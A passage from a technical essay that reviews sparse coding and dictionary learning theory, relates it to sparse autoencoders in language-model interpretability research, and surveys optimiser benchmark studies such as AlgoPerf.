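Σ ‖yᵢ − Axᵢ‖² + Σ S(xᵢ)

where the penalty S favours coefficient vectors with few nonzeros. If we knew every x, finding A would be an ordinary least-squares problem, which is convex. With both unknown, the score is not convex, even when y, the atom a and the coefficient x are single numbers. If y = 1, then a = x = 1 fits perfectly and so does a = x = −1, but halfway between them a = x = 0 has an error of 1. In larger problems, flipping an atom's sign or reordering the atoms doesn't change the fit either, so every good solution has a huge number of equally good copies.

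### How the heuristics work

Nearly all practical methods use alternating minimisation, which fixes A while improving the coefficients, then fixes the coefficients while improving A, and repeats. Olshausen and Field's rule takes small gradient steps in both halves:

r = y − Ax

x ← x + α(Aᵀr − ∇S(x))

A ← A + α r xᵀ

The residual r is the part of the patch that the current atoms do not reconstruct. The first two lines repeat until x settles, and the third moves each active atom towards the residual in proportion to its coefficient. Later versions often drop the penalty and limit the number of nonzero coefficients instead.

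In a small example, the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every sample is a copy of one of them. The current guess is A₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and A₂ = (0, 1), and each sample gets one nonzero coefficient, for the guessed atom with the largest inner product. The sample (0, 1) has inner products of 0.6 with A₁ and 1 with A₂, so it goes to A₂, which fits it exactly. The sample (1, 0) has inner products of 0.8 and 0, so it goes to A₁ with a coefficient of 0.8, leaving a residual of (0.36, −0.48). With α = 1, the update moves A₁ to (1.088, 0.216), which becomes (0.981, 0.195) after rescaling to length 1. A second update and rescaling give (1.000, 0.007).

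K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, improves one atom at a time. It takes the samples that use the atom, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and replaces the atom with the leading singular vector of the remainder, the single direction that fits it best. In the example, only copies of (1, 0) use A₁, so K-SVD finds the true atom in one update. The older method of optimal directions solves the least-squares problem for all atoms together.

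These rules can get stuck. Suppose there are three perpendicular true atoms, and the starting guess contains the first atom twice and the second once. A sample of the third atom has an inner product of zero with every guessed atom, so all its coefficients are zero and no guessed atom ever moves towards it. A random start almost never produces exact zeros, but milder versions of this problem happen, and users often run the method from several starts and keep the best result.

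### Incoherence

Even with A known, finding the sparsest x for an arbitrary y is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case. The problem becomes easy when the atoms differ enough from each other. A dictionary with atoms of length 1 is μ-incoherent if the inner product of any two atoms is at most μ/√n in absolute value. (This μ is unrelated to the curvature μ of earlier sections.) For 16 × 16 patches (n = 256) and μ = 1, no two atoms may have an inner product above 1/16 in absolute value.

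If x has fewer than √n/(2μ) nonzeros, no other solution is as sparse, and a linear program finds x. For these patches, the limit is eight atoms. Above that, a different set of atoms, no larger than the first, may reproduce the same patch.

### The algorithms with proofs

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave the first efficient algorithm that provably recovers a dictionary. It covers only square dictionaries (m = n) and samples without noise. The samples are the columns of a matrix Y = AX, where A is the dictionary and each column of X holds one sample's coefficients. Each row of X holds one atom's coefficients across all samples, and it is mostly zeros because each sample uses few atoms. Adding two rows gives more nonzeros. If each is 10 per cent nonzero, the sum is about 19 per cent nonzero. The rows of X are therefore the sparsest linear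 combinations of the rows of Y. The algorithm finds them with a sequence of linear programs that minimise the sum of absolute values, a convex substitute for the number of nonzeros.

The theorem allows about √n nonzeros per sample and requires on the order of n² log² n samples. For n = 256 that is about 2 million, taking the constant as 1 and using natural logarithms, as in all the estimates below. About n log n samples, or 1,400, are enough to determine the answer. Spielman and colleagues also proved that their approach fails once samples have more than about √(n log n) nonzeros.

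For overcomplete dictionaries, the main obstacle is the circular dependence between A and X. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) avoids it by finding which samples share an atom before any atom is known. If two samples each use k = 3 atoms with coefficients of 1 or −1, their inner product is a sum of nine terms. When they share no atom and μ = 1, each term is at most 1/16 in size, and with random signs the sum is typically below 0.2 in size. When they share one atom, the term for that atom is 1 or −1, so a threshold of ½ on the size of the inner product separates most cases.

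The algorithm links the samples that pass this test and groups them into overlapping clusters, one for each atom. The samples in a cluster vary most along their common atom, so a singular vector recovers it. K-SVD's update does nearly the same thing, which helps explain why K-SVD works.

With k = 10, the inner product of two samples has 100 terms, and its typical size is about 0.6 even when the samples share no atom. That is above the threshold, so the method is limited to roughly √n/(μ log n) nonzeros. The method also compares all pairs of samples. For m = 512 and k = 3, the theorem requires about 200,000 samples, and comparing them takes on the order of 10¹³ operations.

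Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proposed two other methods for incoherent dictionaries at about the same time. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) allows about n^(1/4) nonzeros. *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013) analyses a version of the practical heuristic, but its guarantee allows only about n^(1/6) nonzeros and requires a starting point extremely close to the true dictionary.

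Two further algorithms allowed more than √n active atoms per sample, but they were much slower. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) assumes that each atom affects only some of the pixels and that the pixel sets of different atoms overlap little. Its algorithm searches through small groups of pixels that tend to be bright together. *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) doesn't assume incoherence. Its algorithm relies on the fact that a high power of the inner product between a sample and a direction u is unusually large on average when u is an atom. It searches for such directions by solving a very large convex problem, which replaces the condition that a polynomial is never negative with the stricter condition that it is a sum of squares.

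The table compares the algorithms. The fourth column fills in n = 256, m = 512 and μ = 1.

| Algorithm | Dictionary | Nonzeros allowed | For 16 × 16 patches | Data or computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square, no noise | √n | 16 | n² log² n samples |
| *A Clustering Approach* | Incoherent | n^(1/4)/μ | 4 | Polynomial |
| *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* | Incoherent, very close start | n^(1/6)/μ | 2.5 | m² samples |
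| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Incoherent | √n/(μ log n) | 2.9 | p²n operations for p samples |
| Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues | Atoms share few pixels | m/log^2.5 n | 7 | About n^(log² n) operations |
| Barak and colleagues | No incoherence needed | A small fixed share of m | 26 at 5 per cent | About n^(log n) operations |

For large n, the limit n^(1/4) allows fewer atoms than √n/(μ log n), but at this size it allows more. Here n^(log² n) is about 10⁷⁴ operations. Barak and colleagues describe their algorithm as "efficient only in the theoretical/asymptotic sense", and its running time grows exponentially with the required accuracy.

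### The heuristics were better

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) started *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* from what they called a startling observation, that simple heuristics far outperformed the new provable algorithms "in running time, sample complexity, and solution quality". Practitioners considered sparse coding a solved problem, although nobody had proved that their methods worked. Arora and colleagues compared this gap between theory and practice to the one between the simplex and ellipsoid methods for linear programming.

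They gave no measurements to show that the heuristics did better, and one earlier test points the other way. Spielman and colleagues tested their method against K-SVD and an online heuristic on small square problems without noise, with n from 10 to 60 and k from 1 to 10. They ran each heuristic from five random starts and counted only the best result. The best variant of their method solved almost every case except the densest ones at n = 10, while the heuristics sometimes got stuck even on fairly sparse problems.

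But these tests used square, noiseless problems, which few applications resemble. The winning variant also differed from the version in the theorem. It added a projection after each atom, and it rescaled the data beforehand because this helped in simulation. All methods ran on 5n log n samples, or about 1,200 at n = 60, while the theorem requires 60,000 even with a constant of 1.

*An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) and *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) lowered the sample requirement to order n log n for slightly modified algorithms. The first paper found that one condition in the original proof needs about n² samples for the version that pairs up columns. Versions of the original method had already worked with 5n log n samples, so the modification probably matters more to the proof than to performance.

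The heuristics' advantage on overcomplete problems probably comes from how they handle the circular dependence between A and the coefficients. If the first guess of A is bad, the coefficients computed from it can be meaningless, and it is hard to prove anything about the later steps. The provable algorithms avoid this by extracting reliable information before they guess A, which requires comparing many pairs or groups of samples. The heuristics skip that work and risk a bad start. The risk is small in practice because a user who sees a poor fit can try again, whereas a theorem has to rule out the failure in advance.

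### Descending an unknown convex function

Arora and colleagues then analysed the heuristics themselves. Their main idea was to stop treating alternating minimisation as descent on the nonconvex score. If we knew the true coefficients x*, the function

f(A) = Σ ‖yᵢ − Ax*ᵢ‖²

would be convex, and gradient descent on it would find the dictionary. The method doesn't know x*, so it can't compute this gradient. But if its guesses of the coefficients are good enough, its steps point in roughly the same direction.

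They defined "good enough" by a correlation condition. Let z be the current guess for an atom, z* the true atom, and g the direction of the update, so that the next guess is z − αg. The condition is

g·(z − z*) ≥ c₁‖z − z*‖² + c₂‖g‖² − ε

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. Up to the error ε, a step along −g must lead towards z*, and more strongly when z is further away. Expanding the square gives the new distance:

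‖z − αg − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2α g·(z − z*) + α²‖g‖²

Substituting the condition adds 2αε and subtracts 2αc₁‖z − z*‖² and 2αc₂‖g‖². If α is at most 2c₂, the terms in ‖g‖² add up to zero or less, so we can drop them:

new squared distance ≤ (1 − 2αc₁) · old squared distance + 2αε

With c₁ = 0.1, α = 1 and ε = 0.0001, each step removes a fifth of the squared distance to the true atom and adds at most 0.0002. If the squared distance starts at 1, it falls to about 0.1 after ten steps and eventually settles at no more than ε/c₁ = 0.001, so the distance itself is at most about 0.03.

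For a convex function whose curvature lies between 2c₁ and 1/(2c₂), the gradient satisfies the condition with ε = 0, and the largest allowed step, 2c₂, is the usual 1/L. The condition is more general because it concerns only the direction of the steps and doesn't require the method's objective to decrease.

The method they analysed first is a simplified Olshausen–Field rule:

x = threshold(Aᵀy)

A ← A + α · average of (y − Ax) sign(x)ᵀ

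The threshold keeps inner products that are at least half the size of the smallest nonzero coefficient the model allows, and sets the rest to zero. If every guessed atom is close enough to a true one, this almost always finds the right atoms with the right signs. The proof shows that correct signs are enough for each step to satisfy the correlation condition and shrink the error by a constant factor, even though the values of the coefficients are still wrong. With m = 512 and k = 3, a step uses on the order of mk ≈ 1,500 samples and 2 × 10⁸ operations, again before constants and logarithms.

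### Why some error remains

The thresholding step gets the coefficients slightly wrong even when the dictionary is exactly right. For example, the true atoms A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0.28, 0.96) have an inner product of 0.28. For the sample A₁ + A₂, thresholding estimates both coefficients as 1.28 instead of 1, which leaves a residual of −0.28(A₁ + A₂). For the sample A₁ − A₂, it estimates them as 0.72 and −0.72 instead of 1 and −1, which leaves a residual of 0.28(A₁ − A₂).

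If both samples are equally common, the average update to A₁ is proportional to −0.28A₂, so the rule pushes the two atoms apart even though they are already correct. This push is the error ε in the correlation condition. A guess stops moving where the push balances the pull towards the true atom.

In a sparse problem the push is small, because two given atoms rarely appear in the same sample. The proof bounds the remaining error in each atom by order k/n with unlimited data and by order √(k/n) with finitely many samples. For k = 3 and n = 256, k/n is about 0.01 and √(k/n) is about 0.1.

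Arora and colleagues also designed a rule that makes the error negligible. Before updating an atom, it removes the component along that atom from all the others, so the unwanted push fades as the guess improves. *NOODL* (Rambhatla, Li and Haupt, 2019) removes the error by correcting the coefficients instead. After the threshold, it takes repeated gradient steps on x and sets small entries to zero each time. In the example, this turns 1.28 back into 1, and the residual disappears.

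The NOODL paper tests its algorithm on synthetic data with n = 1,000, m = 1,500 and 5,000 samples per step. At k = 10, 20 and 50, NOODL's error kept falling to 10⁻¹⁰, while both of the 2015 rules stopped with a clear error in the dictionary, even though one of them is guaranteed to have almost none. That guarantee assumes "polynomially many" samples without saying how many, so 5,000 may have been too few. NOODL was also much faster than a popular online heuristic from 2009, so in this case a provable method beat one that practitioners used. But the test used data that fit the model y = Ax exactly, which real images do not.

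### What is insight and what only helps the proof

The correlation condition seems to be an insight, because it explains why a family of heuristics works and helped Rambhatla and colleagues design a better one. The method for finding a starting dictionary also contains a useful idea. It picks two samples u and v, weights every other sample y by (y·u)(y·v), and computes the direction in which the weighted samples vary most. If u and v share exactly one atom, that direction is close to the atom. With k = 3 and m = 512, only about one pair in 57 shares an atom, but the program can recognise such pairs because the weighted samples vary much more in one direction than in any other. The method doesn't require the number of atoms in advance, which users normally have to guess.

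The theorem about this starting method guarantees nothing for image patches, although the method may well work on them. It requires μ to be below a small multiple of √n/(k log³ n), and that expression is only 0.03 for k = 3 and 16 × 16 patches. No dictionary with twice as many atoms as pixels can have μ below about 0.7. Even with k = 1, such a dictionary can meet the condition only when n is at least around ten million.

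Other parts of the analysis look like proof-only changes:

| Ingredient | Why the proof needs it | Evidence on whether the method needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A start within about 1/log n of every true atom | The threshold then finds the right signs | Rambhatla and colleagues report that NOODL also converges from outside this region, though more slowly at first |
| New samples at every step | The samples stay independent of the current dictionary | NOODL also worked when it reused one batch |
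| A projection after every step of the original Olshausen–Field rule | The dictionary stays near its starting point and cannot grow too large | Arora and colleagues say it may not be needed, but ran no test |
| A projection at the end of the starting method | The starting dictionary cannot be too large | They suspect it is unnecessary, but ran no test |
| At most about √n/(μ log n) nonzeros | The threshold fails above this limit | NOODL converged with k = 100 at n = 1,000, where the formula gives 4.6 for μ = 1 |

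Each projection requires solving a convex optimisation problem, which adds a lot of computation to a simple rule. Arora and colleagues note that without the projection, the Olshausen–Field rule might drift away from the true dictionary in some cases. Practitioners have run the rule without it since the 1990s, which suggests that such cases are rare. Comparing the rule with and without the projection would be easy.

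The close start matters more. For n = 256, 1/log n is about 0.18, but a random vector of length 1 is typically about 1.27 from the nearest of 512 atoms, hardly better than the 1.41 between perpendicular vectors. Starting from a random sample with three active atoms reduces the distance to about 0.9. Practitioners use both kinds of start. Arora and colleagues write that these often work but that they don't know how to analyse them.

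### How sparse is sparse enough?

The sparsity limit √n/(μ log n) is the clearest sign that the theorems and the applications concern different problems. For 16 × 16 patches with μ = 1, it allows about three active atoms, and an unspecified small constant in the proof lowers this further. Even μ = 1 is generous, since a random dictionary of 512 atoms has μ of about 4.5, which lowers the limit to 0.6 atoms per patch before the constant is applied.

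Practitioners use more atoms than the theorems allow. The 2006 paper on K-SVD used up to ten for each 8 × 8 image patch, while the limit for n = 64 and μ = 1 is 1.9. Even with a known dictionary, the coefficients would be guaranteed to be unique only for up to four atoms. Applications such as noise removal don't need that guarantee, because they can use any set of atoms that reconstructs the patch well. The theorems bound the distance to a true dictionary, which may not exist for photographs.

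The evidence about the limit is mixed for data that do have a true dictionary. Arora and colleagues wrote in 2015 that alternating minimisation doesn't appear to work much beyond the limit, even empirically. But NOODL succeeded at k = 100, which is more than twenty times the formula's value and three times √n. Both findings can hold if the outcome depends on the constants, the starting point or how the method computes coefficients. Rambhatla and colleagues took their NOODL result to mean that one could improve the bound by moving away from incoherence.

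The proofs also require too many samples. NOODL's theorem needs on the order of mk² new samples per step, which is 15 million at m = 1,500 and k = 100, but the experiment used 5,000. In a separate test with k = 3, about one sample per atom was enough.

### Later theorems

Niladri Chatterji and Peter Bartlett studied the starting point in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (2017). Rambhatla and colleagues cite it under a title ending "with random initialization" and credit it with exact recovery from random starts, but say this happens only in very high dimensions. In a later version, subtitled "Local Convergence Guarantees", Chatterji and Bartlett thank a colleague for finding an error in the incoherence assumption of an earlier version. Why random starts work for problems of practical size remains unexplained.

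Other theorists raised the sparsity limit. With a known dictionary A, recovery is possible even when the number of nonzeros is proportional to n, provided that A has the restricted isometry property, meaning that it hardly changes the length of any sparse vector. Random matrices have this property. In *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, Novikov and White (2022) came close to this limit when A is unknown and overcomplete, with a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no starting guess.

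Their algorithm resembles the 2015 starting method, but it uses one sample yⱼ at a time, weighting every other sample by its inner product with yⱼ. If yⱼ has s active atoms, the weighted samples vary most within the s-dimensional subspace those atoms span. Repeating this for other samples gives many subspaces, and two that share one atom intersect along that atom. This first estimate is rough but good enough to identify the active atoms and their signs, after which simple averaging improves the dictionary as far as the data allow. An earlier method by Sun and colleagues handled samples this dense only for square dictionaries and needed more than n⁸ samples.

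The allowed number of nonzeros is n divided by slightly more than log⁶ n. This is almost proportional to n when n is huge, but it is only 0.009 for 16 × 16 patches (n = 256) and doesn't reach one until n is about 25 million. In the densest allowed case, the algorithm may also need on the order of n⁴ samples, or 4 billion for these patches, though Novikov and White expect that a better analysis could reduce this to n³.

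The assumption about the dictionary may be a worse problem than the constants. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues argued in 2014 that a real feature should involve only a small part of an image, so most entries of each atom should be close to zero. Matrices with the restricted isometry property typically have dense columns, so they are probably a poor model of the dictionaries people want to learn.

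## What does sparse coding theory say about sparse autoencoders?

Interpretability researchers have revived sparse coding to study the internals of language models. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that splits a model's activations into parts that people may be able to understand.

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A single number usually responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more features than the list has numbers, with each feature as a direction and only a few features active at a time. This is the sparse coding model y = Ax, where y is the list of activations, the columns of A are the feature directions and x gives each feature's strength.

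### One pass instead of many

An SAE has an encoder, which estimates x, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from x:

x = ReLU(Wy + b)

ŷ = Ax + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, A and c together to minimise the average of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ |xⱼ|

This is the sparse coding score with the sum of absolute values as its penalty. The entries of x are called latents, and they often outnumber the activations by a factor of 16 or more. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

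SAEs differ from sparse coding mainly in how they find x. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every y, while an SAE's encoder needs one matrix multiplication and one ReLU. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the encoder is trained once and reused for every later input. If W = Aᵀ and b is negative, the encoder is nearly the thresholding step that Arora and colleagues analysed in 2015.

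A single encoder pass can get the coefficients wrong when several features are active, as an example with three features in two dimensions shows. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart, and coefficients are never negative. With W = Aᵀ and b = 0, the encoder is correct when only one feature is active. For y = A₁, the values before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so x = (1, 0, 0). For y = A₁ + A₂, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Doubling W corrects the pair but makes the coefficient twice as large as it should be when only one feature is active. Iterative methods repeatedly correct x using the residual y − Ax, which halves the error at each step in this example.

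### Why one pass must leave an error

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU must fail to recover the sparse code x for some inputs, whatever its weights W. The proof assumes m features in n < m dimensions, with up to k ≥ 2 active at once. It also assumes that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so an iterative method could recover x up to signs.

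The proof assumes that the encoder always recovers the correct feature strengths, and derives a contradiction. When each feature is present alone, the encoder's values before the ReLU form an m × m table with one row per input feature. The diagonal entries must be the correct strengths, and all other entries must be zero or negative. When features 1 and 2 are present together, the values before the ReLU are the sum of rows 1 and 2, because the encoder is linear up to the ReLU. Feature 1 must still have the correct strength, so row 2 must contribute exactly zero to it. The same argument applies to every pair, so the table is diagonal and has rank m. But the encoder computes all these values linearly from only n numbers, so the table's rank is at most n, which is less than m.

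The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed combination and doesn't bound the size or frequency of errors. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that such encoders usually succeed on random data if they start near the true dictionary. In the example above, the encoder found the right features and misjudged only their strengths.

Iterative sparse coding matched the true coefficients over 10 per cent better than a sparse autoencoder did on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders, each with 16,896 latents, on activations from GPT-2 Small. They scored each latent by having one copy of GPT-4o describe what activated it and a second copy use that description to predict which new examples would activate it.

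| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active latents per token | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (a standard SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Two layers | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The iterative method, which the theory favours, had the largest error, though it also used the fewest latents. Its descriptions were no better than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues blame their training set-up, which they had not optimised for this scale.

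The encoder's single pass may not be the main problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) kept the dictionary that an SAE had learned on synthetic data and replaced its encoder with an iterative method. The results still fell short of those with the true dictionary, where the same method recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested, including on new combinations of features. So most of the error came from the learned dictionary A, which the theorem about encoders does not cover.

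### A training rule with a recovery theorem

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, asked when training does find the true dictionary. Their method controls how often each latent is active by adjusting its bias, which is its entry in b. Every 50 steps, the method lowers the bias of any latent that is active more often than its target and raises the bias of any that is almost never active. The full version, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), divides the latents into ten groups with targets from 10 per cent of tokens down to 0.1 per cent, so that different groups can learn common and rare features.

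The theorem says that after a fixed number of steps, every true feature has at least one latent that points almost exactly along it. It assumes that:

- each token has at most a fixed, small number of active features, with coefficients that are never negative;
- of the tokens that contain one feature, a share far below 1/√m contains any particular other feature, where m is the number of features;
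- all features occur about equally often, up to logarithmic factors, and are strong enough when they occur;
- the entries of A are independent Gaussian numbers;
- the SAE is wide enough.

The proof also holds every bias fixed, so it does not cover the bias adaptation that the method is named for. Chen and colleagues justify this by showing that each latent's values before the activation function stay approximately Gaussian, so one well-chosen bias keeps the activation frequency at its target.

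The proof starts with so many random latents that, for each feature, at least one already leans towards it. This requires a width of roughly m(1/p)^(1/h²) or more, where p is the target frequency and h is the feature's strength. With three equally strong active features, 1/h² is 3, so m = 384 and p = 0.01 give 384 million latents, but in simulations about 1,150 or fewer were enough. The proof assumes that latents train independently. In practice, once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the residual and the others move towards different ones. With 50 equally strong features, the formula would require 10¹⁰⁰ latents per feature, although a feature that is sometimes much stronger than the rest needs far fewer.

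Chen and colleagues tested GBA on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 66,000 latents and 100 million tokens. At equal sparsity, GBA reconstructed activations about as well as TopK, the best of the other methods, and better than an SAE with the absolute-value penalty, and it needed little tuning. Its features were also more consistent across three random seeds than TopK's, but those of the SAE with the absolute-value penalty were even more consistent in three of four comparisons. The consistency comparisons covered only the top 0.3 or 0.05 per cent of latents (about 200 or 33). Nobody knows the model's true features, so the experiment could not test what the theorem guarantees.

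### Different seeds, different features

Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might help them check that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a single such list exists. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. A matching algorithm paired latents across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

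Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between runs with different seeds. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear meanings, so each run misses features that another run finds. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it. SAEs with the absolute-value penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

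Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the nonconvex loss, which has many local optima. Sparse coding has the same problem with random starts.

### Tests against random baselines

Researchers often judge SAEs by how well a language model can describe their latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this score by training SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. These models had learned nothing, yet SAEs from the larger ones scored about as well as SAEs from trained models. A control that gave each token a new random input every time it appeared scored near chance.

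Features from random models, however, mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that a random network may preserve this structure. If so, an SAE can find real patterns that come from the text and not from anything the model learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, it compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions were kept near their random initial values, and with SAEs whose decoder or encoder weights were frozen at those values. The best of these partly random SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72)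 and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

These headline figures make the baselines look more random than they were. The best baseline let each direction turn until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8, so the learned component could be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. When the directions were frozen, the SAE explained 58 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 85 per cent for a trained one, and its editing score was about 0.6. Training therefore improves the directions, but the description and detection scores barely reflect the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs as such.

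### Comparisons with simple probes

A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to detect a known concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary probes with probes on SAE latents. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent gain. SAEs also seemed to help find spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple baselines did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, notes that few earlier papers had made such rigorous comparisons and leaves open whether a future form of SAE might do better.

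Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes on a few meaningful SAE latents, which the team had expected to generalise better because they would pick up fewer accidental patterns. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

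Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs in an ICML position paper, arguing that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This is plausible, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept and an SAE does not. A researcher can also check each suggested concept on new data, so this use doesn't require the SAE to have found the true dictionary.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the training method rather than in sparse coding itself. On all eight Gemma-2-2B datasets, iterative inference with a learned dictionary detected concepts better than TopK SAEs. On Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to beat a probe on the raw activations. But in their synthetic tests, classical dictionary learning also failed when the number of features grew large.

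### Which assumptions are in doubt

The assumption that features rarely occur together is the least realistic for language. With m = 65,536 features, the limit of 1/√m is 0.4 per cent, and because concepts in language are often nested, some pairs far exceed it. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The first should be active whenever the second is. An SAE can activate one latent instead of two by building the L direction into its "lion" latent and leaving the general L latent off. This reconstructs the activations just as well but makes the general latent unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction loss can separate two features that always occur together. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 256 features, recovery collapsed as the co-occurrence rate approached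 1/√m, or about 6 per cent.

Features also differ greatly in how common they are. Korznikov and colleagues measured how this affects SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When frequencies varied by a factor of up to 20,000, to resemble the long tail in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four still explained about 71 per cent of the variance, because the common features account for most of it.

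Iterative methods can handle more active features than a single threshold can. SAEs on Gemma-2-2B typically keep 80 to 320 latents active in 2,304 dimensions. The limit for thresholding from the previous section, √n/(μ log n), is about six active features at μ = 1. Iterative recovery with a known random dictionary needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, or about 1,700 for 320 active features out of 73,728. But researchers chose the 80 to 320 range as a setting, and nobody has measured how many features a language model uses at once.

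It is harder to test whether a true dictionary exists. Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as the features the model itself uses. SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features, which fits that view but does not prove it, since SAEs can fail to recover a true dictionary even when one exists. For example, in the equal-frequency test by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK, a popular SAE design, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

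## How can useful folklore be told from tricks that only looked good?

Experimental claims often fail to transfer too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimisers whose developers reported training models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. For eight of them, the reported speedup was a factor of 2. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW, including five from that list, and tuned AdamW as carefully as the others. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

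### Fifteen optimisers and no winner

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Robin Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) found more than a hundred optimisers in the literature, most of them tested only by their inventors. They ran 15 popular ones on eight problems, from a noisy quadratic function to image classifiers and a network that learned to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. Each optimiser had four tuning budgets: one run with its default settings, or 25, 50 or 75 runs with random settings. They also tried four step size schedules and repeated the best settings with ten random seeds. The whole study took 53,760 runs.

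No optimiser was consistently best, and Adam remained competitive. Performance differed about as much between optimisers as it did when a single optimiser was re-tuned or run with a new random seed. Running several optimisers with default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning one of them. The problems did not include transformers, so these results are weak evidence about language models, where Adam clearly beats SGD.

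### The AlgoPerf competition

AlgoPerf, the benchmark from the first section, began with an open competition. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its 18 entries from ten teams. Each entry had to reach the targets on eight tasks and handle six altered tasks that the organisers did not reveal in advance, such as one with a different activation function.

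In one track, entrants supplied a single range of hyperparameter settings for all tasks. The organisers tried five settings per task and counted the fastest run, then repeated this with different seeds for a total of five rounds and took the median. In the other track, entries received no outside tuning but had three times as long.

Distributed Shampoo, which rescales gradients with whole matrices instead of one parameter at a time, won the first track. It trained about 28 per cent faster than the baseline, a tuned variant of AdamW, but only about 2 per cent faster than the runner-up. Schedule-Free AdamW won the second track and was the only entry to beat that track's baseline, training about 8 per cent faster.

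No entry reached the target on every task. Shampoo, one of the winners, was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation. On one image classifier, only one entry reached the target reliably. Shampoo, the baseline and one other entry each reached it at least once in five attempts and narrowly missed it in the rest, so a test with one seed could have made any of them look like a success or a failure.

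Average speeds could also mislead, because the calculation treated every miss as if the entry had reached the target at the time limit. An entry called CASPR Adaptive ranked third in average speed despite earning a valid score on only four of the eight tasks.

### Two careful benchmarks that disagree

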